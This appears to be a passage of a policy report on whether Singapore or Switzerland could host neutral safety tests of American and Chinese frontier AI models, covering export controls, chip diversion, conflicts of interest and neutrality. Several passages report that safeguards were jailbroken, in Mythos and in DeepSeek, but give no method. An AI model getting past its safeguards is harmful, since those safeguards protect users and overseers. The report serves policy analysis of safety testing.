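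A week later, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reported that the US government had barred non-Americans from Mythos and that Singapore could lose access to the best American models. The order is no longer in force. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and there is no public sign of an exemption for the British institute or any other allied tester. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

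An administration official told reporters that the government acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and because Anthropic had refused to pause the release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique found only a few minor flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This testing evidently did not reassure Washington, so a good result from Singapore might not either.

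Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Commerce Department can put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security, and it can require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the order was novel in treating a model as a controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. The department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful because Lutnick withdrew it so soon.

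The Commerce Department could therefore send another such letter at any time. It does not publish these letters, and they often come before wider public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If Singapore had been testing Fable 5 on 12 June, the test would have stopped that evening, and Singapore might not have been allowed to see the reason.

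### Allied testers' access since June

American allies have had mixed success in getting access to American models. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, although similar American organisations took part. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* does not establish why. The reason may be the White House's request that month to hold new models back from the institute. OpenAI, however, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in late August or early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

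Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects access to shrink further because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He wrote that any British strategy that relies on Britain's testing institute for more than two years "is unserious" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The November test suggests he may be too gloomy about Britain. But Britain is a close ally with the most experienced testing institute outside the United States, while Singapore would be asking for the same access and also inviting Chinese experts to help choose the tests.

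A University of Surrey paper on the June order advised medium-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. That is good advice for a neutral host, because Singapore's agreement with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, and only a written promise from the American government might have.

### American rules on weights and chips

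No published American rule now requires a licence specifically for exporting model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have put export controls on some weights, but the government never enforced it. In November 2026 the Trump administration formally removed most of the rule, including the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer could probably send a closed model to Singapore, provided that the weights weren't going on to a forbidden user such as a Chinese intelligence service. Having Chinese testers at the site would inevitably raise the question of whether they were.

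Encrypting an American model's weights might not exempt them from export controls. American export law generally doesn't count a file as exported if it stays properly encrypted on its way to the recipient. But a sealed machine in Singapore would have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Nobody there could read them, but the Commerce Department would have to decide whether that is enough to keep the transfer from counting as an export.

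The same November rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that chips are more likely than usual to be diverted from these countries. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Singapore could therefore rent chips within its borders from Amazon or Google without a new licence, but a supplier would need one to sell it the same chips for its own laboratory. Renting would be easier, but the neutral laboratory would then rely on chips owned by an American company.

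The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate, or roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. A host using 100 of them would be well below it, even if Chinese developers ran their own models there. But the threshold applies to the total that a data centre and its linked sites supply to Chinese companies, so the host shouldn't share a site with large Chinese customers.

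A Chinese developer could not simply bring its own American chips either, because exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance in May.

Singapore has a strong reason to be careful because countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, as Stan (2026) noted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Singapore would have to show that its laboratory was not a back door to American computing power. It should be able to do so for a test that lasts a few weeks and leaves complete logs, but it would need to agree on the arrangements with Washington before any Chinese developer arrived.

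### The American companies' own bans

American developers keep Chinese customers out even where the law doesn't require it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to organisations anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it doesn't serve. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore can't open an account, though Singapore's government can.

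Anthropic's terms would complicate even a simple test over the internet. If the Singapore AI Safety Institute let Chinese experts write the questions and read the answers, Anthropic might regard that as giving a banned customer access through someone else's account. The host would need a written exception, which Anthropic could grant whenever it liked, since it sets the terms.

The companies also fear that competitors will copy their models, and longer tests would expose more. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, requires large numbers of them, so a test of 200 short questions would yield too little text to be of much use. Tests of agents produce far more text. Ten attempts at a British cyber range could leave a record of up to a billion tokens, including some of the model's own reasoning and commands. Those records would be valuable training data for a competitor. The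 host could remove most of this risk by giving the other side only the scores.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their export control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require permission to export the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

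The distinction in the ministries' draft between using a model and moving it abroad would affect a host most. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not accessing that model over the internet. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A tester in Singapore could therefore send questions to a model running in China. Loading the same closed model into a sealed machine in Singapore would probably count as deployment abroad, and the draft does not appear to exempt encrypted weights. Testing on a sealed machine best protects both sides' secrets, but it is also the method most likely to need Beijing's permission.

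Beijing seems to want to know about exports more than to stop them. On 22 October, six days after the ministries published the draft, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, said that in most cases control does not mean a ban, but that companies would have to register at once, even for exports already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list yet.

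An open-weight model does not count as public until its developer publishes it. If Singapore wanted to examine the weights of DeepSeek's next model on its own machines a month before release, DeepSeek would first have to deal with the Chinese ministries. An office in Singapore would not let a Chinese developer avoid this, since Beijing reversed the sale of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

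Beijing could also stop a test by not letting the testers travel. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the data company Bright Data, told Ang that researchers at some Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government. This is one businessman's remark, and it describes a duty to notify the government, not a need for its permission. Researchers from Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so some researchers could evidently travel. Still, spending weeks at a foreign site with an unreleased model is a much bigger request than attending a two-day meeting.

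Both governments also want to examine new models themselves. Since 2023 China has required a security assessment for public AI services that could influence public opinion. The requirement covers services offered within China and doesn't forbid a second test elsewhere. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing before release, and Anthropic offered the government more early access as part of settling the dispute over Fable, according to ITPro. A foreign host should expect to test a model after its home government does, and so to have only a few days with it before launch.

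### What a host may test

The rules come to this for a host in Singapore, if China's final list matches the October draft:

| Model | Over the internet | With the weights on the host's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, released (American or Chinese) | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| American, closed, released | An account, on the company's terms | The company's consent; Washington could require a licence |
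| Chinese, closed, released | An account, on the company's terms | The company's consent and registration; a licence if the technology is restricted |
| American, unreleased | The company's consent; Washington may ask it to wait | The company's consent; Washington could require a licence |
| Chinese, unreleased | The company's consent | The company's consent and registration; a licence if the technology is restricted |

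A Chinese model that contained a prohibited technology could not go abroad at all. Washington could also restrict online access to a closed American model, as it did in June.

The law treats American and Chinese open-weight models much alike. Differences in access come from what the companies choose to publish. A host could start testing the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro immediately, but it would have to negotiate for months to examine GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos 5 to the same depth.

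Beijing is in a weaker bargaining position because the American government already learns a good deal about Chinese models without a host, as CAISI did when it assessed Kimi K3 with the British. China would learn more from a neutral test than the United States would, so Washington will want something in return. The most valuable things Beijing could offer are early access to unreleased models and a look at the closed models that some Chinese companies sell alongside their open ones.

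### What each side would gain or lose

Washington would benefit mainly by learning that a Chinese model was dangerous before anyone could download it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, so a test a few weeks before release is far more useful than the same test afterwards. American officials could also expect Beijing to take a danger more seriously if Chinese experts had helped to measure it. But they would be letting foreigners study models they regard as security assets, and they might seem to be moving towards the global governance that Trump has rejected.

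Beijing would get a say in the tests and a better view of closed American models. It could also use the results to respond to CAISI's comparisons, in which it had no part. But if the tests showed Chinese models to be dangerous, Washington could cite them to justify new restrictions. Beijing would find it harder to call a finding from Singapore groundless than one from the US Commerce Department.

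How embarrassing a bad score is depends on the test. In a test of hacking ability, the most dangerous model is also the most capable, and it would probably be American. Washington might not mind that much, given how Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results. A bad score in a test of safeguards is more embarrassing because it isn't also a sign of capability. DeepSeek has the most to fear from such a test, because both CAISI and Neo Research got past its safeguards easily. Moonshot AI and Alibaba did better in Neo Research's test and might be easier to persuade. They sell abroad as cheaper alternatives to American developers, and a good result from Singapore could win over customers who worry about Chinese safeguards.

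American companies have a newer reason to hesitate. The June order followed one company's claim that it had broken another's safeguards. If a host in Singapore found a jailbreak in an American model, the developer could lose its foreign customers within hours. Anthropic warned that recalling models for such narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A sensible company would want Washington to promise beforehand that the developer would be told of any finding first and given time to fix the problem, and that a finding alone would not lead to an export order. Officials may well refuse to make that promise.

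Companies gain something from outside testing, or OpenAI would not keep giving its models to the British institute. Good testers find problems that the developer missed. But American developers can already get this from Britain, CAISI and private firms, none of which requires them to accept Chinese involvement. A neutral host can also offer them the same scrutiny of their Chinese competitors.

### The best case for consent

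The American government has lately been friendlier to Singapore than its chip rule implies. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology" and praised Singapore's cooperation. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) also reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. Helberg was talking about data centres, not safety tests, but Singapore could also offer to let American officials inspect a testing laboratory, as long as it made Beijing the same offer.

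Washington has also made narrow exceptions. The letter of 26 June let selected organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 while the general ban stayed in place. According to Baker McKenzie, the Commerce Department has since January reviewed licences for selling chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal. To qualify, exporters must meet conditions that include third-party testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. A licence for a test in a neutral country could be similarly narrow, naming one model, one site, the people allowed in and the dates.

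Singapore could ask for such an exception now, because the Commerce Department is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. The Treasury helped write that rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release. His department is probably the one in Washington best placed to allow a shared test.

Beijing's draft is even less restrictive, since a test over the internet seems to need no licence. A first round could therefore use only released models, and neither government would have to sign anything. Singapore's own staff would put the same questions to closed American models over the internet and to Chinese open-weight models on rented chips, then give the scores privately to the developers and both governments. If Chinese experts helped to write the questions but never saw the American models' answers, the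 American companies would have little reason to object.

The second round would be harder, because it would cover unreleased models, still over the internet, in the days between the governments' own reviews and the launch. OpenAI already gives Britain this kind of access, but the American companies and the White House would have to extend it to a country that also works with Beijing. Shipping the weights of the best closed models to Singapore looks unlikely in the next year or two, since the developers have the most to lose from it and either government could easily forbid it.

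A government that never formally agreed to a test can easily dismiss the result. Before testing begins, Singapore should at least ask each government to state in writing that it does not object to the test and will read the scores.

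## Do both governments regard Singapore as neutral?

Both governments treat Singapore as a useful partner, but neither treats it as neutral ground. In 2026 Beijing ordered a Chinese-founded company in Singapore to undo its sale to an American buyer. Washington announced that it would require a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, because it fears China will end up using them. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would trust Singapore to test its AI models.

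### Openness and legal neutrality

On 21 November 2026, at the end of a four-day visit to China, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told Singaporean reporters that the country wanted "to be a place that is open" to technologies from everywhere. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that he gave self-driving cars as an example. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. Wong accepted that some split between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, but hoped that countries could choose freely in the rest. Frontier AI models are among the most sensitive and high-end technologies, so any such split may make it harder for a neutral country to host tests of both countries' models.

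Singapore's ministers don't promise to keep an equal distance from the two powers. In September, a member of parliament asked how Singapore was positioning itself between an American-led AI group and a Chinese-led one. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, answered that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives", her ministry reported (MDDI, 2026). Singapore decides case by case, based on the initiative's purpose and whether joining serves the country's interests. Teo mentioned a Cyber Dialogue with the United States, a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and a United Nations agency's AI commission on which she sits with American and Chinese members.

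Legal neutrality is a stricter commitment. A neutral state stays out of other countries' wars, and a permanently neutral one also promises in peacetime not to join a military alliance. Singapore has made no such promise. It isn't a treaty ally of the United States, but American ships and aircraft have used its bases under a 1990 agreement, which the two governments extended in 2019 until 2035. Singapore also buys American fighter jets and trains pilots in the United States, but China has been its largest trading partner in goods since 2013.

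Beijing has objected to Singapore's military ties before. In November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan and kept them for about two months.

Singapore has no legal duty to treat the two powers alike. It could accept such a duty for the tests alone by signing the same agreement with each government on access, inspections and the release of results. That would be much easier than changing its foreign policy, and it would give both governments specific terms to hold Singapore to.

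### Beijing and the sale of Manus

Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 to escape Western regulators' suspicion and raise money abroad more easily. That December it sold itself to Meta for US$2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to unwind the deal. As Ang reported, being a Singapore company did not protect Manus, because it still had enough of a presence in China for Beijing to claim jurisdiction. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who heads Roedl's China practice, said regulators had looked "straight through the Singapore holding structure" to where the technology came from.

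Beijing objected to the sale of Chinese technology to an American company, and it doesn't seem to have held it against Singapore. In November, Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang each met Wong, and the two countries welcomed the start of talks to upgrade their free trade agreement.

The case still matters to a testing host because Beijing could likewise order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model during a test, even if a Singapore subsidiary formally owned the model.

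### Chips that pass through Singapore

American suspicion has more to do with chips than with models. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Wong's explanation is that sellers ship most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore straight to other countries. This is legal, but it makes it hard to know where the chips end up. Wong admitted that Singapore has "no control, no visibility" over their use in other countries, according to *S'pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (Yew, 2026).

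The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm based in Singapore. It allegedly sent more than US$7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that officials who searched Megaspeed's subsidiary in Indonesia found server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that the chips were never installed. Some of what Megaspeed did was legal at the time. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) points out that data centres in South-East Asia could lawfully rent computing power to Chinese companies until Washington acted in November.

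The two governments have taken these steps so far:

| Date | Action | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore began investigating several firms, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in buying servers. | The Megaspeed investigation continues. A former chief executive received a stern warning for misleading the police and may not re-enter Singapore. |
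| February 2025 | Singapore prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the servers would go. | No verdict is known. |
| June 2025 | American export officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore, with the government's help. | The American investigation continued. |
| 16 November 2026 | Washington announced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries. | Singapore is discussing "trusted access" for legitimate companies. |
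| 23 November 2026 | Washington moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related firms, two of them also in Singapore. | The firms need American export licences, which they will probably not get. |

Singapore has complaints of its own. Its home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The most serious complaint concerned Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore. When a reporter asked the prime minister on 24 November whether the Americans had helped enough, he said that Singapore had asked for information and "not all of it was forthcoming".

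At the same press conference, he said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore doesn't want companies to use it to get round them. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore and the United States are working out a way for the United States to enforce the controls itself. American officials would then learn more about who uses computers in Singapore, and Beijing might reasonably ask whether they would also learn about Chinese models being tested there.

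The chip cases are weak evidence that Singapore could not guard a laboratory. Singapore struggles to track chips that change hands several times and mostly never enter the country, whereas a laboratory would be one building with a list of visitors. The prime minister says that Singapore can monitor chips deployed within the country, and the 2025 inspection shows that it lets American officials check. However, the cases are strong evidence that Washington would worry about leaks if someone proposed bringing American models and Chinese experts together in Singapore, because American officials have already spent a year looking for missing chips.

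Washington's new rule also resembles Beijing's treatment of Manus. It will require data centres in Singapore to find out whether their customers have parent companies in China, however many subsidiaries are in between. Both governments now give more weight to a company's ties to another country than to its registration in Singapore. Singapore can offer a safe site and fair rules, but it cannot make either government treat a foreign model or chip as Singaporean.

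### The offer on "trusted AI data centres"

On 1 December, two weeks after the chip rule, Jacob Helberg of the US State Department told reporters, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." Such a standard would presumably cover who may use the chips as well as where they are. Helberg said that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question" because someone "from the other side of the world" may be using it, as Garekar reported.

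Some of this would help a neutral host. If a data centre's operators can prove who used which chips, and for what, they have part of the evidence needed to show that a test ran as agreed. Singapore would also gain experience in writing technical rules that a great power accepts.

But Helberg was explaining how Washington means to keep "untrustworthy entities" away from its most sensitive technology, and the people it has in mind are mainly Chinese. If the standard comes to mean "no Chinese users", a laboratory could not admit Chinese testers and still call itself trusted. Singapore should ask for an exception for safety tests while the standard is still under discussion. It would be wise to tell Beijing about the exception too, because Chinese officials are otherwise likely to see the whole standard as an American security project under a Singaporean name.

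### Two American declarations and a Chinese invitation

Singapore has been part of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI and its supply chains, since the group's first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. It signed a non-binding declaration there with Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States (MDDI, 2025). The government told Parliament the following month that it had taken part "on the basis of mutual benefit" (MDDI, 2026).

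The Pax Silica declaration gives the United States a special place. It cites President Trump's call for alliances that promote "trusted technology" and "strengthen the prosperity of America and its allies and partners". NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the wording. Singapore took on no legal obligation by signing the declaration, but a Chinese official arguing that Singapore had taken a side would probably start with this text.

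In November 2026 Singapore signed a second document under Pax Silica, the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The article appeared on 16 November, the day Washington announced the chip rule. The other four countries newly subject to that rule are not on the list, so Singapore was the only one of the five that Washington treated in the same week as both a partner against technology leaks and a likely source of them. Singapore explained that Pax Silica is a platform for practical cooperation and builds on a long technology partnership with the United States, according to a summary in the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026).

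China has invited Singapore to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body that Beijing promotes. Teo told Parliament on 9 September that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other work with China. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Singapore will chair in 2027, had no common position on either WAICO or Pax Silica. Singapore does not appear to have answered China yet.

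Singapore has given Washington two signatures and Beijing none, but that count somewhat exaggerates the difference. Joining an organisation is a bigger step than signing a non-binding statement, and Singapore has had less time to consider it. But if Singapore turns WAICO down and then offers to test Chinese models, Beijing will notice that the refusal came first. Joining would cause the opposite problem in Washington, where officials already dislike anything that resembles global governance of AI. Singapore may find it easiest to leave the invitation unanswered for as long as it can.

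### Anthropic shares, OpenAI's money and Chinese offices

GIC, which invests Singapore's national reserves and has government ministers on its board, owns part of Anthropic, whose models a host would have to test. It first invested in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round, and led a US$30 billion round in February 2026, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026). Eight months later, Singapore's digital ministry signed its agreement with Anthropic on evaluating models.

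Anthropic's planned public share sale might value the company at up to US$2 trillion. If GIC held 1% of the company, an assumed figure, its stake would be worth US$20 billion at that valuation. A 5% fall in the share price after a bad test result would then cost GIC US$1 billion, roughly what Singapore plans to spend on public AI research through 2030.

There is no evidence that GIC has tried to influence Singapore's testers. Its interest would be clearest in a test of safeguards, where any Anthropic shareholder would want Claude to do well. Any Chinese developer that scored worse than Anthropic would immediately object to GIC's stake.

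Leaving Anthropic out wouldn't solve this, because Singapore has financial ties of some kind to all three leading American developers. OpenAI has pledged S$300 million to Singapore's AI sector, nearly a third the size of the government's own research plan, and Google DeepMind has opened a laboratory there. Singapore also depends on these companies' products. More than 1,500 officers of the government's technology agency use Anthropic's Claude Code to build and maintain digital services, so a serious flaw in Claude would be a problem for Singapore as well as for Anthropic. This dependence creates a conflict of interest, but it also gives Singapore a good reason to want an honest test.

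Chinese companies' ties to Singapore are more ordinary. Tencent and Alibaba use it as a base for expanding abroad, and Chinese technology firms there offer people with doctorates in AI between US$150,000 and US$273,000 a year. The prime minister called Chinese investors "a tremendous plus" for Singapore because they bring technology and employ Singaporeans. The salaries create a less visible problem, because these firms want to hire the same specialists a host needs. Testers who hope to work for Alibaba or OpenAI soon have a reason to be lenient when testing those companies' models.

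Singapore could reduce these conflicts without selling any shares. It could publish the size of GIC's stake, bar anyone with an interest in a developer from working on the tests, and make testers wait a year or so before joining a company whose model they have examined. Graders from both countries could check a sample of the scores. These measures would give a fair-minded official in either capital specific safeguards to cite, though they would not satisfy someone who believes that the Singapore government directs everything within its borders.

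### Would ties to both countries make Singapore fair?

The case against Singapore is that a tester must be able to publish results that hurt either side, and Singapore depends too heavily on both to risk hurting either. It needs American chips, models and weapons, and Chinese trade and investment. In AI, it depends more on the United States. Washington can cut off its access to AI models overnight and to chips within months, while China's leverage lies mostly in trade that has little to do with AI. A Chinese official could conclude that Singapore will favour the United States on AI.

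Singapore's response to the American order of June 2026, which briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, gives this view some support. When a member of parliament asked what the government would do about such restrictions, the ministry did not criticise the order. It said that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access to the best models and that Singapore should "be realistic" (MDDI, 2026). It added that most users didn't need those models and that the government would spread its risk by working with several providers. This was sensible economic advice, but it doesn't suggest that Singapore would resist much if Washington stopped a test.

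The reply is that ties to both powers give Singapore a reason to be impartial and also protect it. If it favoured one country's models, it would risk its business with the other. Each power would lose something by punishing Singapore for an unwelcome result, because American forces use its bases and companies from both countries run their Asian business from there. A host with no ties to either power would have less reason to favour one, but neither would lose much by punishing it.

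The events of 2026 support the second half of this reply better than the first. Both governments put pressure on companies in Singapore, and both kept the dispute narrow. Beijing undid one sale and then opened trade talks. Washington restricted chips, then praised Singapore again two weeks later. Singapore also showed some independence by complaining openly about the FBI and by telling reporters in Beijing that it would help Washington with information on chips. But neither government has yet had to react to a finding from Singapore that its own country's best model is dangerous.

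A host with something to lose on both sides may also be timid. The easiest way for Singapore to keep two important partners happy is to say nothing unpleasant about either, and its AI Safety Institute already leaves the names of models out of its most detailed results. American and Chinese officials would learn little from a host that stayed even-handed by never reporting anything serious. Singapore could guard against this by having software release the agreed scores automatically when a test ends, so that no minister has to decide whether to publish them. This works for a venue or an operator, but it would not help a judge, who has to decide how to word a verdict.

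### Views of Singapore as a tester

The plainest praise for Singapore's testing comes from Anthropic, which does business there and so has an obvious reason to be polite. When the company opened its Singapore office in October, its co-founder Ben Mann called the country a leader in responsible AI with a long record of investing in model testing. Dale Finlay, who runs Anthropic's business in South-East Asia, said the government had "done years of work testing and evaluating models".

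Helberg praised Singapore for its cooperation on export controls, not for its testing. That cooperation makes Singapore more acceptable to Washington as a host, but may make it less acceptable to Beijing. The American government did test a model with Singapore in the 2024 pilot, which suggests it thought the institute competent, at least for a low-stakes exercise.

China's nearest thing to an official endorsement came when Premier Li met Wong on 21 November. According to Singapore's foreign ministry, they discussed international coordination on AI safety and welcomed a completed project in which IMDA and the Chinese state institute CAICT compared their countries' AI governance frameworks. The project should save companies from duplicating compliance work, but it didn't involve testing any models. Singapore has also matched its AI Verify testing framework to NIST's framework for AI risk. Because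 Singapore has made both comparisons, its officials are unusually well placed to draft a test plan in terms that both Americans and Chinese would recognise.

Analysts have written mostly about business. Ang wrote in June that foreign governments were beginning to challenge Singapore's neutrality, citing Manus and the American order. The Lowy Institute's *Has Singapore made itself indispensable as a gateway for Chinese AI?* describes Singapore as building a bridge between Chinese AI firms and Western capital and "testing both superpowers' patience". Even if both governments tolerate Singapore as a gateway for money and talent, they may not tolerate a testing laboratory there, but a laboratory would at least offer them something they can't easily get elsewhere.

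Tan Kiat How suggested a more encouraging comparison in his September speech. He said Singapore became a financial centre despite its small market because companies and investors from different parts of the world could operate there with confidence. Lee reported that Tan wanted Singapore to play a similar part in putting AI to use. The comparison could extend to testing, because Singapore's financial regulator does penalise powerful foreign firms. In 2025 it fined nine financial firms, including the American bank Citibank and the Swiss bank UBS, over weak controls against money laundering, and the big banks stayed. But an AI developer that dislikes its test results can refuse further tests, whereas a bank needs the regulator's licence to do business in Singapore.

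## Would Switzerland be accepted more readily?

Both governments would probably accept Switzerland more readily than Singapore as a place to hold tests, but not as the country that runs them. Unlike Singapore, Switzerland is legally committed to neutrality, and American and Chinese officials have already met in Geneva to discuss AI. But it has no known government institute for testing frontier models. Being based in Switzerland has also earned less trust in technology than in diplomacy. The United States banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software even after the company had moved customer data to Zurich, and a trusted Swiss maker of cipher machines turned out to belong to foreign intelligence services.

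### Neutrality in law and in practice

The European powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, and the Swiss constitution has mentioned neutrality since 1848. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) traces the legal duties of neutrality to the Hague Conventions of 1907. According to its *Neutrality* (2026), a neutral state must stay out of other countries' wars, give neither side military support, and keep both sides from using its territory. If it lets private companies export military equipment, it must treat both sides equally.

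These duties apply only during a war between states. In peacetime, the law of neutrality would not oblige Switzerland to treat American and Chinese models alike, so a testing agreement would have to require equal treatment, as it would in Singapore. If the United States and China went to war, for instance over Taiwan, Switzerland could not let either side use its territory for military purposes, and a laboratory that measured how well each side's models hack networks might count as such a use. Switzerland would probably have to stop the tests for both sides at once. A promise by Singapore to do the same would be less convincing, because American forces use the bases there.

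Switzerland has recently applied its rules to the United States. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, it rejected two of five American requests to fly over its territory, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war*. It also stopped approving new exports of war materiel to the United States, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026). American buyers could keep using their existing licences, which the government had judged irrelevant to the war. These refusals were fairly small, but a neutral host would have to be able to make them.

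A sceptical Chinese official could point out that in 1951, during the Korean War, Switzerland restricted exports of strategic goods to the Eastern Bloc but not to other countries, according to E-International Relations. Strategic goods now include advanced chips and AI models.

### Sanctions on Russia and the vote of 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions. The Swiss government considers this compatible with neutrality because the law of neutrality restricts military support, not economic measures. But that August Russia turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia and Russia's in Ukraine, saying that Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" (Cyprus Mail's *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine* (2022)).

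Russia has since used Switzerland as a venue anyway. In May 2025 an unnamed source ruled out Geneva for talks with Ukraine because of the Swiss position, according to TASS's *Geneva not to be venue for second round of Russia-Ukraine negotiations*. Nine months later a Russian delegation met the Americans and Ukrainians in Geneva. The Russian ambassador said the choice was logistical and repeated that Switzerland was no longer neutral, according to TASS's *Russia still views Switzerland as not neutral*. The talks broke off without significant progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A government can evidently send people to a country whose neutrality it denies, so Beijing might take part in a test in Switzerland even if it didn't consider the country neutral. It would be much less likely to accept a Swiss verdict on a Chinese model.

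On 27 September 2026 more than 70% of Swiss voters rejected a stricter form of neutrality, which would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war unless the United Nations had adopted them first. Switzerland therefore remains free to impose sanctions on China in a war over Taiwan. The proposal would have all but ruled this out, because China has a veto in the UN Security Council.

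Beijing has not reacted as Moscow did. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported the vote without criticism and quoted the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, as saying the country would remain neutral. One news report is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, but they have less to complain about than the Russians because Switzerland did not join the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang.

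### American and Chinese officials in Geneva

Switzerland is used to hosting talks without joining them. In November 2025, the United States and Ukraine asked it to organise a meeting in Geneva on the American peace plan. Swiss diplomats kept in contact with all parties but took no part in the discussions, according to the FDFA's *Ukraine* (2026). A country hosting AI tests would have a similar role.

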